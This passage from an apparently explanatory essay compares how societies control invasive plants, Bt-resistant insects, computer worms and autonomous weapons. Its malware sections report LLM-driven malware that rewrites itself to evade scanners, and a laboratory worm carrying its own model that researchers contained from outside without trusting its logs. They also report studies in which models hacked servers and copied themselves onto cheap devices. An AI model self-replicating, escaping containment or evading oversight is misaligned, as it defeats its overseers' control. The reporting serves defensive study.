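Economists who have compared the costs and benefits of screening have mostly found that it pays. Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff found that the Australian programme had a net economic benefit, according to the University of Notre Dame's *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs*. They deliberately used low estimates of the damage from invasions and high estimates of the value of ornamental plants, which should have biased the result against screening. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an economic analysis that found the system became profitable within a decade and would save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. For animals, UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* describes an estimate that screening reptiles and amphibians at the US border would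 bring a net benefit of $54,000 to $141,000 per species.

A rough calculation from Soto and colleagues' figures supports the same conclusion. Their 162 species cost an average of about $4.8 billion each between 1960 and 2022. These species had well-documented costs, so a typical invader probably costs far less, and the damage was spread across many countries. But even if an invader cost one country only 1% of that average, or $48 million, the 16-to-1 test would fail only if a harmless plant were worth more than about $3 million. Some crops are worth much more than that, but most new garden plants probably are not, since gardeners can buy something similar instead.

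The argument is weaker when the damage comes long after the benefit. If a harmless plant brings its benefit immediately and an invasive one does all its damage 46 years later, a discount rate of 3% a year cuts the present value of the damage by about three-quarters, and the break-even ratio rises from 16 to about 64. Keller and colleagues allowed for delay by calculating the value of screening over periods from 10 to 500 years.

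The 90% and 70% may be too high, which is a harder problem for the screeners. Lonsdale lists several ways such tests can overstate a screening system's accuracy. Researchers may calibrate and evaluate the system on samples from the same set of species, often one with an unnatural mixture of extreme pests and harmless plants. (In the original Australian set, 286 of the 370 species were weeds.) The people answering the questions may already know which plants are weeds. They may also describe how a plant grows in its new home, where it has escaped its natural enemies, although a border official must judge it by how it grows in its native range. And some plants take hundreds of years to become invasive, so a species counted as harmless today may be an invader that has not yet started to spread. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, the break-even ratio at a 2% base rate would be about 25 instead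 of 16.

*Weed risk assessment*, a review that drew on statistics, economics and psychology, concluded that screening systems are usually not accurate enough when the base rate of weeds is low, even after counting the costs and benefits of the decisions. This conflicts with the economic studies of the Australian programme, and the disagreement is partly about inputs that nobody has measured well, especially the base rate. The economic case for screening seems stronger for ornamental plants, where rejecting an import costs little, than for new crops and pasture grasses. But pasture plants appear to become weeds unusually often, so the case for screening them may not be much weaker.

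For plants in the middle band, "further evaluation" could mean a field trial, but an informative trial might take ten years or more, and the plant could escape from it. Smith therefore argued for abolishing the category and giving every plant a yes or no. Regulators of other hazards face the same choice when no test can be safe and informative within a reasonable time.

### Leaving some of the pest alive

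The weed test assumes that a plant's traits stay roughly as they were when the assessor scored them. Insect pests can evolve quickly enough to make a defence obsolete within a few years. *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) is a soil bacterium that makes proteins poisonous to certain insects. Since 1996, farmers have grown cotton and maize genetically engineered to produce these proteins in their tissues. Nearly every larva that feeds on the crop is exposed to the poison, so a rare larva that can survive it has an enormous advantage.

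The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by requiring farmers to leave part of their crop unprotected. A farmer growing maize with a single Bt toxin in the Corn Belt, for example, had to plant 20% of the crop with ordinary maize, no more than half a mile from the Bt fields. This area, called a refuge, is meant to keep large numbers of susceptible insects alive so that they can mate with the few resistant ones.

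Each insect carries two copies of the gene that determines resistance. If resistance is recessive, an insect survives on the Bt crop only when both copies are the resistant version. If one copy in a thousand is resistant, about one insect in 500 carries a single resistant copy and still dies on the crop, while only one in a million ($0.001^2$) carries two and survives.

If ten million larvae hatch in a district where 20% of the crop is refuge, eight million hatch on Bt plants, and about eight of those survive. The other two million hatch in the refuge, and all become adults if nothing else kills them. If the insects mate at random, each of the eight survivors will almost certainly mate with a fully susceptible insect. Their offspring inherit one resistant and one susceptible copy of the gene, so the Bt crop kills them. Without the refuge, the survivors could mate only with each other, and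 all their offspring would be resistant.

The change in the gene's frequency can be calculated. If $r$ is the share of the crop in refuge and $q$ is the frequency of the resistant version, then in the next generation the frequency is

$$q' = \frac{rq + (1-r)q^2}{r + (1-r)q^2}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $q = 0.001$, the frequency rises only to 0.001004. Reaching 10% takes about 250 generations, or more than 80 years for an insect with three generations a year.

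The calculation depends heavily on having enough refuge and a toxin dose high enough to kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene. Scientific advisers to the EPA defined a high dose as 25 times the amount needed to kill susceptible larvae. The table shows what happens when either condition is not met, still assuming random mating and no disadvantage to carrying the gene.

| Refuge | Insects with one resistant copy that survive on the Bt crop | Generations until the gene's frequency passes 10% |
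|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | About 250 |
| 1% | None | 14 |
| 20% | Half | 5 |

A full refuge with a weak dose does worse here than a tiny refuge with a strong dose. A weak dose lets insects with one copy of the resistance gene survive, and at the start these insects outnumber those with two copies by about 2,000 to one.

### What happened in the fields

The pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton seeds, is the best comparison. It was itself an invasive species, which reached the United States about a century ago. Farmers in Arizona planted refuges from 1996, and the insect remained susceptible to Bt cotton for the next decade. In 2006, a programme began releasing huge numbers of sterile moths. These served the same purpose as refuges, because a resistant moth that mated with a sterile one had no offspring. Farmers could then plant Bt cotton almost everywhere. In 2018, the US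 government declared the pink bollworm eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas.

India approved Bt cotton in 2002 and also required refuges, but many farmers did not plant them. By about 2010, pink bollworms there were resistant to the original toxin, and within a few more years they were also resistant to cotton that made two toxins. The two countries differed in other ways, including climate and the length of the cotton season, so refuges cannot explain the whole difference in resistance. But evidence from China also suggests that refuges help. In the Yangtze valley, farmers began sowing second-generation hybrid seed because it was cheaper. About a quarter of the resulting plants lacked the toxin and acted as an accidental refuge, and early signs of resistance in the pink bollworm reversed.

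The strategy has also failed where the dose was too low. Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues (2011), in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, studied Iowa fields where a beetle larva was damaging Bt maize. Farmers had grown the same type of Bt maize there for at least three consecutive years, and larvae from those fields survived on it better than larvae from elsewhere. That maize never produced a high dose against rootworms. In South Africa, the maize stalk borer became resistant within about eight years of the first Bt maize. Its resistance was dominant, so an insect needed only one copy of the gene to survive. Susceptible mates from a refuge then do little good, because at least about half of the offspring are still resistant.

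*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) reviews 25 years of monitoring across 73 cases, each consisting of one pest species, one country and one toxin. In 30 cases the pest had not become less susceptible, in 17 there were early warnings of resistance, and in 26 resistance had made the crop less effective, up from three in 2005. Refuges can therefore delay resistance under the right conditions, but they should not be expected to prevent it permanently.

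Using two toxins at once can delay resistance longer. If resistance to each requires two copies of a different gene, each at a frequency of 0.001, only one insect in a trillion can survive both. Engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for independent backup pumps, and the calculation can fail for similar reasons. One mutation may protect against both toxins. More often, farmers have already used one toxin alone for years, so many insects already resist it when the two-toxin crop is introduced, and the crop relies largely on the other toxin.

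Refuges also create a conflict of interest between farmers, because each one loses some yield to insects in the refuge while the whole district benefits from the insects' continued susceptibility. Seed companies can avoid this by mixing ordinary seed into every bag, so farmers can't choose to skip the refuge. But larvae crawl between plants, and one that takes a few bites of a Bt plant before moving to an ordinary one gets a low dose of the toxin.

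### Which security measures still help

Regulators should decide whether to allow a self-propagating species before it is released, because they cannot recall a weed the way they can recall a faulty kettle. Border checks will sometimes fail, so regulators also need surveillance and money set aside to respond quickly while an infestation is still small. Even a species that never evolved would justify these measures, including a permitted list, if it spread fast enough and did enough harm.

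Approvals need to expire when a hazard can adapt. A test showing that a Bt crop kills 99.9% of larvae applies only to the larvae alive at the time, whereas a relief valve that passes its test can keep its certificate for years. The EPA therefore gave Bt crops registrations with end dates and required companies to monitor for resistance. Adaptation can also make the strongest defence a poor choice. Planting Bt cotton on every hectare kills the most insects this year but selects for resistance fastest, so the regulator has to keep some hectares free of it.

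Secrecy does not help regulators control insects or plants, because neither can exploit knowledge of the rules. The EPA had to publicise the refuge rule because thousands of farmers had to follow it, and Australia publishes its 49 questions. Deterrence does not work either, since these organisms cannot weigh the risk of being caught, and they have no motives for a regulator to investigate.

Fines and unannounced inspections are still useful against the people involved, because an importer may describe a plant too favourably and a farmer may skip the refuge. Officials who confuse controlling people with controlling the organism may police farmers carefully while the toxin dose is too low for any refuge to work.

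Tests can mislead a regulator even though plants and insects don't change their behavior to pass them. A plant may seem harmless in its native range because local insects eat it, or in a short trial because it has not yet begun to spread. Surprise inspections would not solve this problem, but longer trials would help, as would trials in conditions closer to those the plant will face after release.

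Probabilistic methods also work better here than they do against terrorists. The response of an insect population depends on the toxin dose, the size of the refuge and the genes already present, all of which scientists can measure at least roughly. They can calculate how a change in the defence will alter the hazard, as the refuge formula does, but they have no comparable formula for how a group of people will change its plans.

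## Malware: code that carries out its author's aims

Malware is software written to break into computers, damage them or steal from them. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Like a weed, a worm can spread a long way from a single copy, but until recently it could not adapt as an insect population does. Its author chose its methods before releasing it. When defenders blocked those methods, the copies kept trying them until the author wrote a new version.

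Since about 1990, some viruses have changed their appearance with every copy to get past scanners that look for fixed patterns. But their authors wrote the method of disguise in advance, and the viruses could not produce a new one once antivirus companies had worked it out.

### Worms that escaped their authors' plans

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. According to the judgment in his later appeal, he wanted to show how weak computer security was, and he meant the worm to use too little computing time to inconvenience anyone. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected some administrators to protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

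Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check machines that were already infected. A machine that reported an existing copy 70 times ended up with ten extra copies, all running at once, and computers across the country slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, but nobody counted them. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but these arrived too late because the network was congested. The one-in-seven rule, which caused most of the damage, came from Morris's own adversarial assumption that defenders would give his program false answers.

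Later worms also went further than their authors seem to have wanted. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that NotPetya, a worm that wiped data in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage, much of it outside Ukraine, although its designers had tried to limit it to that country. WannaCry, which encrypted data earlier the same year, caused about $1 billion. It stopped spreading after seven hours because a security researcher registered a web address that the worm checked for, which acted as an accidental kill switch. Halstead and Righetti think that with modest changes to the code, either worm could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. A single line of code can therefore greatly change how much damage a worm does, and the author may not know which line.

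### Infections that outlasted their operators

Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. It infected millions of Windows computers. Every day the infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Defenders worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses themselves. In March 2009 Conficker's authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

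Up to this point Conficker looked like a responsive hazard, but all the responses came from two groups of people, its authors and the defenders. Then its authors gave up. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken over the addresses, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

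Conficker is about the closest real case to the thought experiment in which every ill-intentioned person vanishes. After it was abandoned, the remaining copies kept trying to spread but no longer adapted to defences, so a defence that worked against them in 2010 still worked in 2015. Such a worm is a passive hazard that reproduces. Defenders have good reason to act on it early, as they would with a weed, but they don't need to expect it to find a way around the patch.

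### Why no scanner can be perfect

Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, proved in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984) that no program can detect every virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector $D$, which examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Then somebody else can write a program $P$ that contains a copy of $D$, runs it on $P$'s own code, and does the opposite of whatever $D$ predicts:

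- If $D$ answers that $P$ is a virus, $P$ stops without infecting anything. $P$ is then not a virus, so $D$ was wrong.
- If $D$ answers that $P$ is not a virus, $P$ infects another program. $P$ is then a virus, so $D$ was wrong.

$D$ gives a wrong answer either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Any real detector must miss some viruses, flag some harmless programs as viruses, or sometimes give no answer.

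The theorem doesn't show that any particular virus is undetectable. An analyst who has found $P$ can add it to a list of known viruses, although someone could then write a new program to defeat the longer list. The theorem also gives no error rate, so a scanner might fail on one program in a trillion or on half of them. Strictly, it applies to computers with unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle check every possible state, but that would take far too long to be useful.

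Defenders who can accept false alarms can easily avoid misses by blocking everything that nobody has approved. Many organisations do this on their most sensitive machines, much as Australia does with its list of permitted plants. An attacker may still find a flaw in an approved program.

The proof doesn't depend on malice, and a very similar argument shows that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever print the number seven. Ordinary software testers seldom worry about this because nobody writes accounting software to contradict its tester. A malware author has that motive and doesn't need anything as elaborate as $P$. The author can test drafts against the commercial scanners until one draft gets past them all. A scanner that caught 99% of last year's viruses may therefore do much worse on this year's, and the gap will be larger the more carefully authors test.

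### Laws for the author and defences against the opponent

Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a blog post from an analyst firm, counts the Morris worm among the disasters that showed the need for internet laws and security norms. The United States already had the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, under which a jury convicted Morris. Britain passed its Computer Misuse Act in 1990. These laws target intentional human acts, such as entering a computer without permission. They can deter people from releasing a worm and punish those who do, but they have no effect on copies already loose.

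Security engineers routinely plan for an opponent who adapts. Under an old rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Companies pay outsiders to attack their networks to test their defenses, much as nuclear regulators use mock assaults. They also limit what each program and user can reach, so that one break-in does not give the attacker access to everything.

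With older malware, the defender's opponent is clearly the author rather than the code. Defenders cleaning up after a worm could treat the code as a passive hazard, since every copy had the same weaknesses, but those planning for next year had to think about the person who would write the next one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, observe that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited the same flaw, and those outbreaks happened because organisations had not installed a patch that had been available for months.

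There has seldom been a shortage of people willing to write malware. Halstead and Righetti describe a period from 1998 to 2005 when individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Few attackers have what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and needs no mistake by the user. In April 2017 a group leaked several that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. It seems that many people had been willing to release a worm but had lacked the skill.

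### Malware that consults a language model

In 2025 Google's security researchers found the first malware that sends requests to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, while it is running. The author of such a program can leave some decisions to the model instead of writing them all beforehand. These are the most informative cases from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and its two successors in 2026:

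| Malware | What the model contributes | What Google found |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands for gathering information and documents | Russian state-backed hackers used it against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's code to avoid detection | Unfinished, with self-rewriting switched off in some samples; unable to break into a device or network |
| HONESTCUE | Writes the code for one stage of an attack | Probably a trial by one person or a small group |
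| PROMPTSPY | Reads the state of a phone's screen and chooses the next action | No apps containing it in Google's app store |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw query a language model in a live operation. The model had little to decide, because the malware prompted it for commands to do a fixed job and ran whatever it returned. PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious, since one version was meant to have a model rewrite its entire code every hour. That would have moved some of the work of adapting the code from the author to the program, but it never worked in the field.

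Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, said that such experiments had not produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts". HONESTCUE's developer seems to have worked the old way, by making small changes from one sample to the next. A single account uploaded all the samples to a public malware-scanning service, and Google suspected that the developer was checking which versions antivirus products would catch.

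PROMPTSPY, which the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) analysed in detail, comes closest to an agent. It gives an AI model a description of the screen and a goal, and the model returns an action such as a tap or a swipe. A separate part of the program supplies the goal, so the same malware could probably serve several purposes. The model, rather than the operator, chooses the steps, though the operator still sets the aim.

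Three of these programs depended on Google's Gemini models, and PROMPTSTEAL depended on a model that another company hosted. This is a serious weakness for the attacker, because a hosting company can close the account. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. PROMPTSPY's developers had expected something like this and had given its operators a way to replace the access keys remotely, but the program still relies on a person to make that change.

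### An adaptive worm in the laboratory

A worm would not have this weakness if it carried its own model. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, described an experimental worm that does. It uses an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run on a single high-end graphics processor. The worm examines each computer, devises an attack for it, and revises the attack if it fails. When the worm captures a computer with a suitable processor, it can install another copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that model.

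The researchers released the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines imitating a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. No human guided it after release. On average it got this far:

| Stage reached | Machines out of 33 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

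Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. Repeated attempts made up for this, since another copy would later attack a machine that had resisted the first. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be about 94%. The worm did worse because some machines resisted many attempts, so the failures were not independent.

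Three other machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. When the worm had access to public documents about these flaws, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded. With older malware, the author would have had to write a new version to exploit these flaws.

Without their authors, Conficker's copies kept repeating the same methods. If the researchers had walked away from this worm on the first day, it would have gone on finding new ones, so patching the flaw it used on one machine would not have protected the next. The worm is a responsive hazard in its own right, although its authors still set its aim. The law should still target the author, but defenders now have to plan for the code as well.

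The researchers had to do so themselves. The worm changed its own code several times after a failed attempt, so they could not rely on any restriction inside a machine it controlled. They enforced its isolation from outside the virtual machines and checked each infection directly instead of trusting the worm's records. Nobody had told it to evade containment or falsify its logs, but these precautions were necessary because it could alter the software the researchers would otherwise have relied on.

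The results are much weaker evidence of how such a worm would do in a real company. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Each could reach all the others, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. One sceptic, quoted in Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026), pointed out that real companies have monitoring, login barriers and other defences that could dramatically change the outcome. The sceptic still called the study an important warning sign and had no doubt that the capability was growing.

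The worm was also less self-sufficient than it looked. The researchers had written special tools for installing new copies, because the model kept making errors when it tried to do this unaided. To save hardware, they ran the model on a shared pool of processors in the main runs, instead of on captured machines. In a separate test, the worm had to install the model on the machine it had captured, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. The worm was slow because it consulted the model hundreds of times for each target. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The slow spread gives defenders time to notice the worm, but faster models would shorten that time.

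However, the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so its activity was easy to recognise. A criminal's version might be harder to recognise.

### How close are worms that need no data centre?

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on the separate skills needed for self-replication. They found no credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. Later models have completed the whole process. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told models to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did so in 6% of the runs where it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both were copying the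 files of an open-weight model instead of their own.

An open-weight model small enough to run on one processor copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, the same model passed from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, after a single instruction at the start. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the researchers had set up the route in advance.

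Such models still need expensive processors, which are mostly in data centres where an operator can switch them off. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in October that this protection may not last. Their research for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggests that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A small model got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of this size could complete many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match it by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate.

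They expect the number of copies of such a worm to double over days, not minutes. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a million in two months, provided nothing slowed the worm down. It would be difficult to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that in the tests GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four trials out of five. In a separate experiment, the researchers split a model among 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each and had too little memory to hold it individually. The model ran, but slowly. Small models also got better at installing themselves when earlier copies left notes for later ones, and their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. Unlike insects, which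 can pass on resistance only through their genes, these copies could pass on what they had just learned.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The second objection doesn't weaken the warning much if the worry is about criminals, who would give the same instructions. The lack of a login is a better objection, because breaking in is often the hardest part. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the tests left out some security steps. Guan's and Air's worms had to break in, but they ran on powerful processors and faced easy targets. None of these experiments combined a small model, cheap devices and a defended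 network, the combination that would matter most.

### Ability, inclination and the cost of being wrong

Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to replicate from its inclination to do so, and they measured only ability. Guan's worm and Anthropic's test programs also spread because people had set them to. These experiments are therefore good evidence of what somebody could release on purpose, but weak evidence about whether a model would start copying itself unprompted. Tests in which AI agents broke into systems without being asked to are more directly relevant to that question.

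Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate the risk of deliberate release by multiplying estimates of how many attackers would have the skill, how willing they would be to attack and how much damage they would do. They also surveyed small groups of security experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The survey described a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage from worms rose to tens of billions of dollars. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to attack.

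The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. But both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative.

Planning for code that adapts by itself may cost less than these figures suggest, because security engineers already assume that human attackers will adapt. The measures Guan and colleagues recommend are mostly established: dividing networks into small sections, checking every request for access, and installing patches faster. These precautions will better protect a company against ordinary intruders even if it is never attacked by an adaptive worm, so a false alarm wastes relatively little.

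Restricting the models themselves is harder to judge. The median respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey thought keeping models behind a company's safeguards would reduce the risk compared with releasing them openly, though mainly by stopping less skilled attackers. They also expected some benefit from giving trusted defenders access four months before open release. Several respondents doubted that four months was enough, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

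## Autonomous weapons: machines that select targets

The experimental worm from Toronto selected which computers to attack without human approval. Some weapons also select their own targets. Governments have regulated the simplest of these, the mine, since 1907, but have had much more trouble regulating newer ones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international talks still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds similar confusion around the Pentagon's plans to put AI into weapons. A useful starting point is how much the person launching a weapon knows about what it will hit.

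### What the user does not know at launch

A soldier who lays a mine knows where it will explode, but not when, or what will set it off. It could be a tank tomorrow or a farmer's tractor in ten years.

With a homing missile, the operator normally picks the target and the missile steers itself there. Some missiles lock on only after launch, so they could lock on to the wrong target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), US Directive 3000.09, still classifies these as "semi-autonomous" if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. The operator's plan determines the target, and the missile cannot detect an error in that plan.

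A ship's missile-defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The crew knows roughly where it will fire and at what kind of object, but not when or at which one. Misidentifying a target can be deadly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing all three crew members.

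A loitering munition circles over an area until it has something to attack. At launch, the user may not know the time, the exact place or the target, but with many models an operator watches the video feed and picks a target before the munition dives. Other systems, such as Israel's Harpy, search and attack without that step. The Harpy dives on any radar it detects transmitting, so its user knows only the area and the kind of target.

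| Weapon | Time | Place | Target | What settles the unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Unknown | Known | Unknown | Whoever sets it off |
| Homing missile | Known closely | Known roughly | Known, if the procedures work | The seeker |
| Ship's missile defence | Unknown | Known roughly | Kind only | The machine, unless the crew stops it |
| Loitering munition with an operator | Unknown | Area only | Often unknown | The operator, before it dives |
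| Search-and-attack weapon | Unknown | Area only | Kind only | The machine |

Users know less about what a mine will hit than about what a homing missile will hit, even though the missile is much more sophisticated. A user may not know what a weapon will hit because it waits for a long time or because it selects the target itself. These problems need different rules, and mine law deals almost entirely with the first.

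### Mines as persistent passive hazards

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many broke loose. The Chinese delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that such mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians at sea. The conference banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them, and required anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they broke loose.

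On land, the main limits are in the 1996 mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. An army may use long-lived anti-personnel mines only in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, and must clear the area before abandoning it. Anywhere else, at least 90% of the mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. All anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must meet the same self-destruction and deactivation limits.

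An army that scatters 10,000 of these mines could therefore leave up to 1,000 that have not destroyed themselves after a month, but only ten that still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of mines, and the backup fails independently of it, the backup can fail in no more than 1%:

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

Multiplying the two rates is reasonable here because a mine doesn't adjust to its timer in order to stay dangerous for longer.

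The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, even those that quickly destroy themselves, and gives each member ten years to clear those already in its territory. It defines them as mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. If a soldier watches a road and detonates the same charge by remote control, the ban doesn't apply, because somebody has chosen the victim and the moment. China, Russia and the United States never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left since late 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

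Mines already in the ground would remain dangerous for decades even if everyone who lays them vanished, but they would not change to defeat a new clearing method. Mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tampers with them, are a partial exception. So are mines designed to go off when an ordinary mine detector passes over them, which the 1996 protocol bans. These mines respond to a safeguard, but only in the way their maker built in.

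### The US directive: who selects the target

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The deadline passed in early September and no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to US policy.

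Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator can select a target by specifying a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by specifying only a model of tank. A commander who sends a weapon against any tank of a certain model has therefore left the choice of target to the machine.

Weapons that cross this line generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Several kinds are exempt, most importantly systems that defend ships, vehicles and bases against missiles or other equipment, if an operator supervises them and can step in. The exemption relies on the operator having time to act, which they may not have when dozens of missiles arrive at once. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review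 when there is an urgent military need.

The directive doesn't ban any weapon, and Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters so. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines weapons that need no further human input and sets out how to get them approved.

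Reviewers must check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Limits like these work much as the 30-day limit does for mines. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a weapon's search area at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, that it mistakes a share $e$ of them for military ones, and that it searches for $T$ hours. Then

$$\text{expected mistakes} = \lambda \times e \times T$$

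If a weapon assesses 50 vehicles an hour and makes one mistake per thousand, it will make an average of 0.025 mistakes in a half-hour search and 1.2 in a full day. A commander can therefore reduce the expected number of mistakes about 50-fold by switching the weapon off after half an hour, without improving its software.

This is the accident method again, which works only while $e$ stays the same. An enemy could change $e$ by driving tanks among buses, or by working out what the weapon looks for and making civilian trucks resemble it. The directive therefore requires tests "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

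### The Red Cross proposal: whether anyone can predict the effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a stricter approach in 2021. Like the Pentagon, it defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those designed or used so that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. States could use other autonomous weapons only where there were no civilians, and only within limits on the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of the attack. A person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

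A weapon that changes how it functions after activation, for instance by continuing to learn, would be an obvious candidate for the first ban, because the version that fires would differ from the one that was tested. But a weapon with fixed software could fall under the ban too. One that reliably attacks every radar of a certain type may have predictable effects in the open sea but quite unpredictable ones near a city, where its user doesn't know who owns the radars.

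| Weapon | US directive (2023) | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship | No senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Loitering munition that attacks only what its operator selects | No senior review | Not covered |
| Weapon that finds and attacks radars | Senior review | Allowed within limits, if its effects are predictable |
| Weapon that finds and attacks soldiers | Senior review | Banned |
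| Weapon that selects targets and keeps learning after launch | Senior review | Probably banned |

Whether a machine is predictable matters more to controlling it than whether it selects targets, but predictability is also harder to check. An inspector can usually find out whether a person has to press a button before each attack, but there is no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" predictable like the one in a thousand for mines. The Pentagon's rule requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets become substantially different from those already approved. That should work for a new software release, but it is less clear how it would apply to a weapon that changes during a mission.

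### Geneva: "elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

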